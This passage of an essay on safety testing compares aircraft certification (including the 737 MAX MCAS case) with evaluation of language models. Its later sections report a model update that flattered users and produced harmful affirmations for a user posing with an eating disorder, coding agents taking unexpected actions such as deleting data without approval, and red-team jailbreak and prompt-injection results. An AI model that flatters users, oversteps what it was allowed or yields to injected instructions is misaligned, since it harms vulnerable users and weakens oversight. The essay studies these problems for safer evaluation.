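The same formula applies to a language model. If a developer runs 1,000 test conversations and none contains a failure of some specified kind, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 1,000. If people then have 10 million conversations a day with the model, the test result is compatible with anything from zero to 30,000 failures a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developer would need 30 million test conversations without a failure.

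AI testers have an advantage over aircraft testers because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Butler and Finelli found a similar exception for slow systems. If the ultrareliable program in their example received only one input a month, and testers could run each input in a tenth of a second, the testers could expect to reach the first failure in 16 days. Butler and Finelli added that somebody also has to determine whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. Checking outputs may be the main difficulty in testing language models. If the people or programs that grade the conversations miss half of the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles, and 1,000 apparently clean conversations are compatible with 60,000 failures a day.

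The bound also assumes that the trials are independent. Test writers often produce many prompts by varying a smaller number of templates. If 1,000 prompts come from 50 templates, and all the variants of a template pass or fail together, the developer has effectively run 50 trials. The bound then rises to 6%, or 600,000 failures a day. In practice, the variants won't always pass or fail together, so they do add some information. *Bounding the Black Box* cites work by Stanovsky and colleagues in which minor syntax changes made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time.

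The 3-in-1,000 bound also applies only to conversations like those in the test. If 1% of real conversations are of a kind the testers left out, such as very long ones or ones in a language they didn't try, the test provides no bound for 100,000 conversations a day. Testers could draw their prompts from real traffic, but a new model may attract new uses that its predecessor's traffic doesn't include. For the same reason, the record of GS Yuasa's industrial cells was limited evidence about batteries in flight.

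Attackers are the worst case for the formula because they don't choose prompts at random. Suppose one prompt in 10 million gets past a model's safeguards. Testers who sample 1,000 prompts will almost certainly miss it and correctly conclude that the average failure rate is low. But an attacker who finds that prompt can use it every time and publish it for others. A low average is useful to a developer worried about accidental harm to ordinary users, but it is weak evidence that the model is hard to misuse.

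### Attempts to learn more from a limited test

Testers can learn more from a finite test by recording more than pass or fail. A language model gives a probability for every possible next token, so testers who can see these probabilities can calculate how likely the model was to give a specified harmful answer, even if it never gave it. They can then use the prompts most likely to produce that answer in their sample to estimate how likely the worst prompts in a much larger sample would be to produce it.

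Anthropic researchers proposed a method of this kind in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They found that the highest probabilities they observed grew predictably with the number of queries, and they reported successful forecasts for up to about a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. The behaviours included helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and seeking power. If $q_n$ is the probability of a harmful answer to the worst of $n$ prompts, one form of the extrapolation is

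$$-\ln q_n = A\,n^{-c}$$

where the testers estimate $A$ and $c$ from their sample. As an invented example, suppose that the worst prompt in 10 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing harm and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-a-thousand chance. A hundredfold increase in prompts has halved the exponent, from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-3}$. If this continues, the worst prompt in 100,000 will produce harm about 3% of the time, and the worst in 10 million about 18% of the time. A tester who sampled one answer to each of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have seen no harm at all.

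This is a forecast, not an upper bound. It fails if the trend changes beyond the range of the data, and the testers can't check that without running the larger test. They also have to specify the harmful behaviour beforehand, and their prompts have to resemble the ones that users will send. An attacker who searches for bad prompts will find the worst ones sooner than the formula predicts.

Conservative Bayesian methods add evidence from outside the test in a cautious way. City Research Online, the repository of City, University of London, lists work on conservative confidence bounds and a 2020 study of how to assess autonomous vehicles from operational testing. In one version, engineers state only a limited belief: before the test, they are $\theta$ sure that the failure rate is no higher than some small value $\varepsilon$. The method considers every set of prior beliefs that is consistent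 with this and uses the least favourable one. After $n$ clean trials, the engineers can be sure that the failure rate is no higher than a target $p_0$, which is larger than $\varepsilon$, with a confidence of at least

$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p_0)^n}$$

For example, engineers who start out 90% sure that a system fails no more than once in 100,000 trials can be at least 96% sure, after 1,000 clean trials, that it fails no more than once in 1,000. From the test alone, they would need about 3,000 clean trials to reach 95%. If they were only 50% sure at the start, the same 1,000 trials would get them to 73%. The result depends heavily on the initial belief, and the formula can't be used to check whether that belief was justified. Boeing and GS Yuasa would presumably have stated high initial confidence in the battery. For a new language model, it is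 hard to say what evidence could support 90% confidence in such a low failure rate before testing.

*Bounding the Black Box*, published in April 2026, proposes a certificate for neural networks modelled on aviation certification. A public authority would first set an acceptable failure probability and define the range of input variations that the certificate covers. Testers would then use a statistical tool called RoMA, which makes many small random changes to an input, records the network's highest confidence score for a wrong answer each time, and fits a normal distribution to those scores. The tail of the distribution gives the probability of an error. A second tool, gRoMA, averages the results over many inputs of the same category and adds a margin for sampling error.

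Fitting a distribution lets testers estimate a failure rate too low to observe directly. This works only if the scores are normally distributed, and a small departure from normality can greatly change estimates far out in the tail. When RoMA's developers introduced typing errors into text for language models, the scores often failed the test for normality. RoMA's estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the true figures in an exhaustive check. The models in that check gave stable answers about 94% of the time, so an error of that size was small relative to their failure rate of about 6%. It would be far too large for estimating a failure rate of $10^{-9}$, the target in the paper's example of an automatic braking system.

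The margin for sampling error creates another difficulty at that target. The paper uses Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to any average of values between 0 and 1. To bring the margin down to $10^{-9}$ with 99% confidence, the testers would need

$$n=\frac{\ln 100}{2\,(10^{-9})^2}\approx 2.3\times10^{18}$$

inputs. Simply counting clean trials would require about 4.6 billion for the same confidence, so for very rare failures the more elaborate method needs 500 million times as much data. The braking example describes the procedure but contains no measured failure rate. The method is more plausible for targets like 1 in 100, where the same formula calls for about 23,000 inputs.

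If the scores aren't normally distributed, the paper suggests choosing a neighbouring set of variations for which they are, such as replacing words with similar ones instead of introducing typing errors. The certificate would then cover word substitutions but not the typing errors that users make. It also excludes deliberate attacks and any input outside the range the authority defined.

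## The Boeing 737 MAX: test pilots, a changed design and delegated approval

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX 8 operated by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines aircraft of the same model crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both accidents, a wrong reading from one sensor triggered an automatic function that repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had considered this malfunction during certification and concluded that pilots could handle it. As with the 787's battery, the test behind this conclusion took place in easier conditions than those in service.

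### How MCAS worked

The function is called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, and at high angles of attack they and their housings tend to push the nose up. Boeing found that this could make the pitch controls too light as the aircraft approached a stall, which the certification rules forbid, so it changed the aerodynamics and added MCAS. MCAS lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian safety committee's final report on the Lion Air crash, gives a second reason for MCAS, which was to make the MAX handle so much like the older 737 that pilots changing over wouldn't need simulator training.

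MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted.

1. A flight control computer compared the angle of attack, as measured by the sensor on its own side of the aircraft, with a threshold that depended on speed.
2. If the reading was above the threshold, the computer moved the stabiliser to lower the nose, up to a set limit.
3. The pilot could stop or reverse this movement with the electric trim switches on the control wheel.
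4. If the reading was still too high five seconds after the pilot stopped trimming, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

On a 737, pulling back on the control column normally interrupts any nose-down electric trim. Boeing designed the MAX to disable that feature while MCAS was operating, because it would have stopped MCAS from working. Pilots could still turn off the electric trim with two cutout switches and then move the stabiliser by turning a wheel.

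The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. On the Lion Air aircraft, the left sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right one, so the computer using the left sensor activated MCAS when the aircraft was nowhere near a stall.

### Which checks Boeing repeated after the change

Boeing first assessed MCAS in late 2012, when the system could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Pilots in a Boeing engineering simulator flew two malfunctions. In one, MCAS moved the stabiliser the full 0.6 degrees when it should not have, and in the other, the stabiliser kept moving for three seconds. Boeing rated both as "major", which means a significant reduction in safety margins or a significant increase in the crew's workload. The two more severe ratings are "hazardous" and "catastrophic".

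In March 2016, during flight testing, Boeing decided that the aircraft's behaviour in low-speed stalls and the signs by which pilots identify them needed improvement. It extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit at those speeds to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original figure. The high-speed limit hardly changed.

A larger movement isn't necessarily more dangerous at low speed. Aerodynamic force increases roughly with the square of airspeed, so at half the speed the stabiliser has to move about four times as far to have the same effect. Boeing's engineers reasoned that a malfunction at high speed was still the critical case and that the 2012 tests of it remained valid.

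| Malfunction | Late 2012 | After March 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS runs to its limit at high speed | Simulator test, rated major | Engineers considered the earlier test still valid |
| MCAS runs to 2.5 degrees at low speed | Not applicable | Accounts conflict |
| Stabiliser moves for three seconds | Simulator test, rated major | Engineers considered the earlier test still valid |
| MCAS activates repeatedly | No simulator test | No simulator test |
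| Faulty sensor triggers MCAS and other alerts together | No simulator test | No simulator test |

KNKT gives conflicting accounts of whether the low-speed malfunction was simulated. It writes in its description of the certification process that pilots tried the full low-speed movement of 2.5 degrees in the simulator and rated it minor, but it concludes in its analysis that nobody ever simulated a movement of that size. Even if the first account is correct, the pilots tested only a single activation that began with the aircraft properly trimmed.

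Boeing's pilots and engineers had discussed repeated MCAS activations, but they considered them no worse than a single one because they assumed the pilot would undo each movement completely. If the pilot undoes only part of each movement, the error accumulates. Suppose MCAS moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees each time and the pilot reverses 1.5. After three rounds, the stabiliser is 3 degrees out of position, which is more than MCAS could move it in one activation.

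The effect of the higher limit also depended on how quickly the pilot responded. According to KNKT, MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.81 degrees in three seconds, or 0.27 degrees per second.

| Pilot stops the movement after | Movement with the original limit | Movement with the new low-speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.54° | 0.54° |
| 3 seconds | 0.60° | 0.81° |
| 5 seconds | 0.60° | 1.35° |
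| 10 seconds | 0.60° | 2.50° |

For a pilot who reacts within three seconds, the redesign adds only about 0.2 degrees. For one who takes ten seconds, it adds 1.9.

Because of the major rating, Boeing didn't have to analyse individual part failures and their combinations in detail, which is required only for hazardous or catastrophic failures. KNKT argues that a part-by-part analysis could have drawn attention to the single sensor. Boeing's confidence in pilots had helped to produce the rating, and the analysis might also have shown how much Boeing was relying on them.

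The rating also determined how reliable the sensor had to be. KNKT puts the maximum acceptable rate at once in 100,000 flight hours for a major failure and once in 10 million for a hazardous one. In more than 240 million hours of 737 flying, Boeing had recorded 25 activations of the stall warning during or shortly after take-off, or about one per 9.6 million hours. Faulty angle-of-attack readings caused most of them. A single sensor was therefore about a hundred times more reliable than the limit for a major failure required, but at best borderline for a hazardous one.

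KNKT also estimates that the MAX's own sensors fail once in a million hours. That estimate is based on a single failure, so it is very uncertain. A 95% confidence interval runs from about one failure in 40 million hours to one in 180,000.

The rules for modified aircraft made the sensor easier to overlook. The FAA approved the MAX as an amendment to the 737's type certificate, which dates from 1967. An applicant for an amendment has to assess the changes and any areas they affect. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, points out that the angle-of-attack sensors were neither changed nor affected by MCAS, although MCAS depended on them. The panel recommended that applicants also examine areas that affect a change.

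The panel found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules for deciding whether the MAX needed a new certificate. But it found that Boeing hadn't consistently updated its safety assessments and other certification documents as MCAS changed. The FAA issued the Type Inspection Authorization in August 2016, five months after the redesign. Test aircraft could therefore conform to the new design while parts of the safety assessment still described the old one.

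### Two ways of allowing for ordinary pilots

Under 14 CFR 25.672, a pilot must be able to counter the initial effects of a failure in a system like MCAS without exceptional skill or strength. Testing this means testing the pilot as well as the aircraft, because the pilot's response can determine whether a malfunction is harmless or fatal. Certification test pilots are unusually skilled and know the aircraft well, so evaluators have to work out what their results imply for an ordinary airline crew.

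For rejected take-offs, engineers do this by adding time. If an engine fails early enough in the take-off run, the pilot can still stop on the runway, but every second of delay uses up more of it. Testers measure how long pilots take to recognise the failure and to operate each device that slows the aircraft. An appendix to the FAA's flight test guide describes how earlier rules lengthened these times.

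Before March 1978, engineers used the measured recognition time or one second, whichever was longer. They added the measured intervals between operating one device and the next, plus one second per action to allow for variation in service. If one crew member had to tell another to operate a device, the engineers added two seconds instead of one. They also had to assume that the aircraft wouldn't slow down during the added time.

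The rules that took effect in 1978 required a two-second delay between the decision speed and the pilot's first action, with the aircraft still accelerating. At 150 knots, an aircraft covers more than 500 feet in that time. The FAA also wanted tests with both company and FAA pilots, and a careful review of any measured recognition time below one second. Pilots had to keep their feet on the rudder pedals and off the brakes, because otherwise they would react unrealistically fast. The FAA later revised these rules.

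For MCAS, Boeing relied on assumptions about how pilots would behave. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) lists four that Boeing used for flight control failures on all its models.

- Pilots will readily recognise a movement they didn't command, and can counter it by moving the controls in the normal way.
- Countering it will not take exceptional skill or strength.
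- Pilots will act immediately to relieve heavy control forces, for example by trimming.
- Pilots will follow the emergency procedures they have learned by heart.

These assumptions were consistent with the FAA's regulations and guidance. The third assumption came almost word for word from the flight test guide then in force. According to KNKT, Boeing also followed FAA guidance in expecting pilots to respond within three seconds.

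The FAA's guidance on autopilot failures uses three seconds differently, as a minimum delay. A test pilot who has recognised a failure in a climb or in cruise must wait at least that long before starting to recover. This makes the test harder to pass, whereas expecting pilots to act within three seconds makes an assessment more optimistic. Boeing did build some delay into its simulator tests by letting MCAS reach and then exceed its limit before the pilots intervened.

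### What the pilots did

The Lion Air captain pulled back on the control column less than two seconds after MCAS first activated, so the assumption about prompt action was correct to that extent. But he used electric trim only after MCAS had moved the stabiliser for ten seconds, and the second time he took eight seconds. MCAS went on to activate more than 20 times in six minutes. After the first officer took over, he didn't trim enough to undo the movements, and the force needed on the column reached 103 pounds, above the regulatory limit of 75.

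A different crew had flown the same aircraft the day before with the same fault. That captain also pulled back within two to three seconds, but the crew took 3 minutes 40 seconds to recognise that the stabiliser was moving by itself. The captain then used the cutout switches, and the crew flew on to Jakarta.

The Ethiopian Airlines captain began to trim about three seconds after the first nine-second MCAS movement ended, but only partly corrected it. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but the aircraft was still out of trim and they had to keep pulling back on the control column. According to the flight data, the electric trim was apparently on again shortly before the crash, and MCAS activated once more.

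On all three flights, the faulty sensor made MCAS move the stabiliser, set off the stick shaker (a device that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall) and made the airspeed and altitude displays disagree. In the simulator, Boeing's testers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have, but did not simulate the faulty sensor. The pilots in these tests therefore saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column become heavier and saw the nose drop, with no other warnings to distract them.

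KNKT thinks the noise of the stick shaker may have kept the crew from hearing the trim wheel. It also points out that MCAS didn't look like a typical runaway stabiliser, which moves continuously, because MCAS stopped when the pilot trimmed and started again five seconds later. Pilots hadn't been told about MCAS, so they could easily have mistaken it for the older speed trim system, which also moves the stabiliser automatically.

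Only one of the three crews, on the earlier Lion Air flight, managed to land. Its success is weak evidence that pilots of ordinary ability could cope, because an off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped by warning the captain that the aircraft was diving. Three flights are too few to estimate what proportion of crews would have succeeded, but one success in three is poor support for Boeing's assumption that trained crews would routinely respond correctly and in time.

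The NTSB concluded that Boeing hadn't adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. It recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure, both on the MAX and on other airliners. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed in the announcement that the recommendations were not an analysis of the pilots' actions.

The take-off method would not have solved the problem by itself, because adding two seconds would only have raised the assumed response from three seconds to five, still far below 3 minutes 40 seconds. A fixed delay suits a rejected take-off because pilots train for that decision and are ready to make it on every take-off. With MCAS, the main uncertainty was whether pilots would work out what was wrong. To find out, Boeing would have needed to reproduce the whole failure in the simulator with pilots who didn't know what was coming.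 A similar difficulty arises when expert AI testers stand in for ordinary users.

A joint study by the FAA and industry reported in 2002 that nobody had a way to evaluate the probability of human error with a particular system design. The NTSB thought better methods probably existed by 2019, and asked the FAA to develop tools for validating assumptions about pilots and then require the use of those tools.

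### Who approved MCAS

Boeing employees made a large share of the compliance findings for the MAX on the FAA's behalf. In 2009 the FAA had authorized a unit of the company to act for it, through an Organization Designation Authorization. Members of the unit can determine whether parts, test set-ups and aircraft conform to the design, and can find that new designs and major changes comply with airworthiness standards. They can also issue special flight permits and some airworthiness approvals.

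The FAA keeps certain tasks for itself, including writing special conditions, preparing the papers that settle unusual certification questions, and making unusual compliance findings. Its staff must also be directly involved in any decision critical to safety. For the MAX, the FAA office responsible for this work also had to supervise Boeing's delegates.

Delegation makes practical sense because certifying an airliner requires far more compliance findings than the FAA has staff to make, and the company's engineers know the design best. A government audit in 2011 found that delegates at one manufacturer had made about 90% of these findings for a new aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review notes that most aviation authorities delegate, and it doesn't consider extensive delegation unsafe in itself if the authority stays properly involved. It also credits the FAA's certification process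 with a major role in aviation's safety record. Only one passenger had died in an accident on a US airline in the decade or so before the review was published.

That record is strong evidence that the system usually works, but weaker evidence that it works for a new automatic function that interacts with several other systems. A process that handles familiar designs well can still miss an unfamiliar interaction.

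The panel found that the FAA had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS and was too little involved to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. Some FAA engineers had limited knowledge of key technical aspects of the MAX, and staff shortages may have reduced the number of specialists who took part. Boeing had described MCAS in fragments across many documents and never presented it to the FAA as one complete function. Nobody singled out MCAS for extra human factors work, so nobody tested how well pilots could deal with it.

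The FAA board that assesses pilot training was not fully aware of MCAS either. Boeing's draft operating manual for flight crews included information about MCAS that was removed during certification. These findings concern FAA offices and boards, and individual engineers may have known more.

The panel also heard of signs that the Boeing employees who acted as delegates faced undue pressure. It recommended that the FAA make sure these employees could speak openly to FAA engineers without fear of punishment. The House Transportation Committee investigated related issues, including conflicts of interest and mismanaged communications during certification.

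Delegating less would have helped only if the FAA had known which decisions to keep. It decides where to get involved largely from the applicant's design descriptions and project plans. If those make a function look minor, the FAA is likely to leave it to the delegates, and is then less likely to discover that the description was wrong. The same can happen if the description was accurate at first but nobody updated it after the design changed.

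### What changed after the accidents

The FAA allowed the MAX to return to service in November 2020. In its review of the aircraft, the FAA (2022) lists the single sensor, the repeated commands and the extent of MCAS's authority as the first three safety issues. The revised MCAS compares both sensors and doesn't operate if their readings differ significantly. It activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and pilots can always counter it with the control column alone. The outcome therefore depends much less on how quickly they diagnose a fault.

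In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which addresses both the assumptions about pilots and the reported pressure on delegates. The FAA must now review and validate the underlying assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates findings on a critical design feature. It must also approve each member of a company's unit, and the Act prohibits companies from interfering with the members' work.

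The Act also directed the FAA to require safety assessments of significant design changes that consider the whole aircraft and use realistic pilot response times. In August 2024 the FAA issued a new rule on system safety assessments and replaced the 1988 guidance that Boeing had used. The response times will only be as realistic as the data on how pilots respond, which is why the NTSB's request for validated methods matters.

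Before the MAX returned to service, the FAA and the Canadian, Brazilian and European authorities had airline pilots with different levels of experience try the revised procedures in a simulator. Such pilots represent future crews much better than test pilots do. The exercise could show whether crews were able to carry out the new procedures. But MCAS was widely known by then, so the exercise couldn't recreate the position of the Lion Air pilots, who had never heard of it.

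## Testers standing in for users and attackers: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Boeing's test pilots stood in for airline crews who knew less about the aircraft and took longer to diagnose a fault. AI testers stand in for ordinary users and for attackers trying to get past a model's safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. Before the release, the users who tried the update had liked it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers had been uneasy. OpenAI withdrew the update within days of releasing it.

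### How OpenAI trained and tested the update

OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains the training and the decision to launch.

To update a model, OpenAI first trains it on examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also made changes involving memory and fresher data.

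Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

The combined model generally did well on offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality. The small number of users who got the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mainly with direct harm by malicious users, and none of the launch tests tracked sycophancy.

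OpenAI's own experts also spent time talking to the model. They didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style. Some also said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between these vague concerns and the good test results, and it launched the update because users had liked it.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, describes one who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger. ChatGPT supplied them. The user was acting, so OpenAI's testers could have tried the same pretence before the launch without involving anyone vulnerable.

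By Sunday, OpenAI could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

### Why the tests missed the flattery

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but no launch test checked for it. An agreed means of compliance for each requirement in the Spec, as in aviation, would have made the missing test easier to notice.

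The people in the A/B test were real users, so they represented the public better than test pilots represent airline crews. OpenAI tracked their ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, but it had already rewarded the model in training for answers that got good ratings. Good ratings in the test could therefore show that the training had worked, but they were poor evidence that the model was good for people. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, a sycophantic model may exploit quirks in the people who judge it instead of improving its answers.

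A trial that measures averages can also miss severe harm to a small group. Suppose one user in 1,000 is vulnerable to flattery. A trial group of 100,000 users would include about 100 such people. Even if all of them switched from a thumbs-up to a thumbs-down, the approval rate would fall by only 0.1 percentage points. With one rating per user and approval around 80%, the difference in approval between two groups of this size has a standard error of about 0.18 points, so the drop would be too small to distinguish from chance variation. Some of the 100 might also give a thumbs-up to the answers that harm them.

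Expert testers can notice a problem that no metric tracks, but there are few of them. Even if 50 testers were a random sample of users, the chance that at least one was vulnerable would be about 5%. They also can't learn from a short test what happens to someone who relies on the model for months. OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't focused on how many people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

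Engineers know to expect less skill from ordinary pilots than from test pilots, although with the 737 MAX they allowed far too little for the difference. Nobody knows how to convert an expert tester's feeling that a model is slightly off into an estimate of harm to users. The expert may be more sensitive to the model's tone than most users, but also less likely to be harmed by it.

Testers' opinions are usable even though they are subjective. Test pilots' handling ratings are subjective too, but pilots give them on an agreed scale with a pass mark. OpenAI had no equivalent for its testers' unease.

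In OpenAI's defence, the warnings were vague, and a company that held back every update some tester disliked might release very little. OpenAI would have needed a record of how often its testers had been uneasy about earlier updates that turned out fine to know how much weight to give the warnings. But it could have asked the testers to investigate what felt wrong before it launched the update.

### Tests with simulated users

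After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch. It said it would block launches based on testers' judgement even when the A/B results looked good. It also planned to let some volunteers try models earlier, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It didn't specify how serious testers' doubts must be to stop a release, so outsiders can't easily check whether it keeps its promise to act on them.

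By 2026, developers were testing for some of these harms more directly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests with simulated users in long conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance on the model. The simulated user responds to what the model writes, so a conversation can go wrong gradually, and graders check every answer, not just the last. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas. Anthropic's June 2026 system card included tests on suicide, self-harm and disordered eating, and its card for the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 covered sycophancy as part of the alignment assessment.

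These tests address the gap exposed by the user who pretended to have an eating disorder. But OpenAI deliberately made its test conversations difficult and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. The results are useful for comparing how well models handle hard cases, but not for estimating how many users a model will harm. Nor can testers learn from a long simulated conversation what months of use do to a real person. The choice of simulated user also matters, since AISI found in April 2026 that the way people phrase their messages affects how sycophantic a model is.

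Evaluators can also start from records of real use. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past sessions and had both Astra and Sol continue each one, while another model simulated the tools' responses. An automated monitor checked for actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without approval. It flagged 34 of Astra's continuations and 73 of Sol's.

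With real tasks, testers don't have to guess what people will ask, but these tasks came from OpenAI employees, who know far more about AI than most users. OpenAI considers the result more informative about use inside the company than outside it.

OpenAI also retests models on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. This method would be less useful for detecting flattery, because people who enjoy an answer have little reason to flag it.

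### Red-teamers and Anthropic's public challenge

A developer has to worry about the most successful attacker. Attackers as a group have more people and more time than any red team, and some have stronger motives. So even though a professional red-teamer is probably more skilled than most people who try to misuse a model, a red team that fails to break a model is likely to make it look safer than it is. The US standards agency NIST recommends human red-teaming competitions partly because real adversaries keep looking for new attacks and adapt them to their target, which a fixed set of prompts can't do.

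Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two such exercises that the company ran on its constitutional classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs. Participants tried to find a universal jailbreak, which here meant a single approach that got detailed answers to every forbidden question on a list. The first exercise was an invitation-only bug bounty on a prototype. The second, in February 2025, was open to anyone.

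| | Bug bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | Seven days |
| Participants | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated effort | Over 3,000 hours | About 3,700 hours |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
| Top prize on offer | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One |

Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days of the public challenge, so a five-day challenge would have ended with no successes. Four participants got through all eight in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline case. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

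Anthropic had changed the system between the two exercises, mainly so that it would refuse fewer harmless questions and cost less to run. The results don't show that these changes made it weaker. If people found universal jailbreaks at a steady rate of one per 3,700 hours, an exercise of 3,000 hours would find none about 44% of the time.

The 3,700 hours of effort amount to less than two years of full-time work for one person. If 10,000 people each used a popular model for an hour one evening, they would exceed that total.

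But the participants had an easier task than real attackers in two ways. An automated grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough to count, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use, it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered them and update the classifiers in response.

A real attacker could therefore need more or less time than the testers did. The testers' successes are more informative than the hours, because they set a lower bound on what attackers with the same access can achieve.

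### How much effort it takes to defeat safeguards

Testers have since begun to report how much effort a jailbreak takes as well as whether they found one. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but that the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse increased 40-fold between two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours, presumably from the same comparison.

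Davies, who works at AISI, found that a model's capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resists jailbreaks. He attributes gains in resistance to engineering effort, which has been uneven. In his tests, a jailbreak for biological misuse took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content.

Seven hours would discourage someone who was merely curious, but it is a small obstacle for a group prepared to spend months on a weapon, if one jailbreak is enough and the developer doesn't detect it.

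Experts can still jailbreak stronger models. In 2026, AISI's red-teamers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

The research nonprofit FAR.AI measures effort in money. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it ran several hundred thousand automatically generated prompts against four models and estimated what an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would probably cost more than $14,000.

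These figures describe an attacker who puts in little effort. For some models, FAR.AI found that real expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area, while Anthropic's challenge required answers to all the questions. The dollar figures are useful for comparing the four models, but nobody can convert them into AISI's hours.

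How much a jailbreak helps an attacker matters as much as how hard it is to find. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on it after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for everyone until 1 July. Anthropic argues in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass was minor because weaker models could find the same software flaws.

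Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, although anyone with access to the weaker models and the report could check the comparison. As of 30 June, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. It has proposed that developers rate jailbreaks by how much they add to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many tasks they work for, how much effort it takes to turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find. On such a scale, one serious jailbreak could matter more than ten minor ones.

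### Whether automated red-teaming solves the problem

If human red-teamers have too little time, developers can train models to attack instead. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* described a model that learned to attack by practising against other models while they learned to resist it. The attacking model specialises in prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, or trying to override its existing instructions.

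OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers on scenarios that it hadn't trained on. GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.1 succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, and the humans' attacks succeeded in 13%. An early version of GPT-Red also discovered a new class of attack that succeeded against GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. After OpenAI used such attacks in training, they succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time.

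This is good evidence that automation widens coverage. But people had chosen the scenarios and defined success, and GPT-5.1 was no longer OpenAI's newest model. OpenAI reports that Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, but Sol had trained against GPT-Red, and other attackers may do better. OpenAI still uses human and outside red-teamers.

OpenAI therefore also tested Astra with attackers whose prompts had not been used in training. The company Gray Swan independently tested Astra on 1,810 attacks from its own competitions. With up to 15 attempts per scenario, the attacks had an estimated success rate of 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against Sol.

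If the attempts were independent and the scenarios equally hard, a success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts would mean about 0.6% per attempt. In OpenAI's own test of similar attacks, the rate was 0.21%. The gap may not mean much because the two tests used different attacks, but one would expect a gap in this direction if a model resists familiar attackers better than unfamiliar ones.

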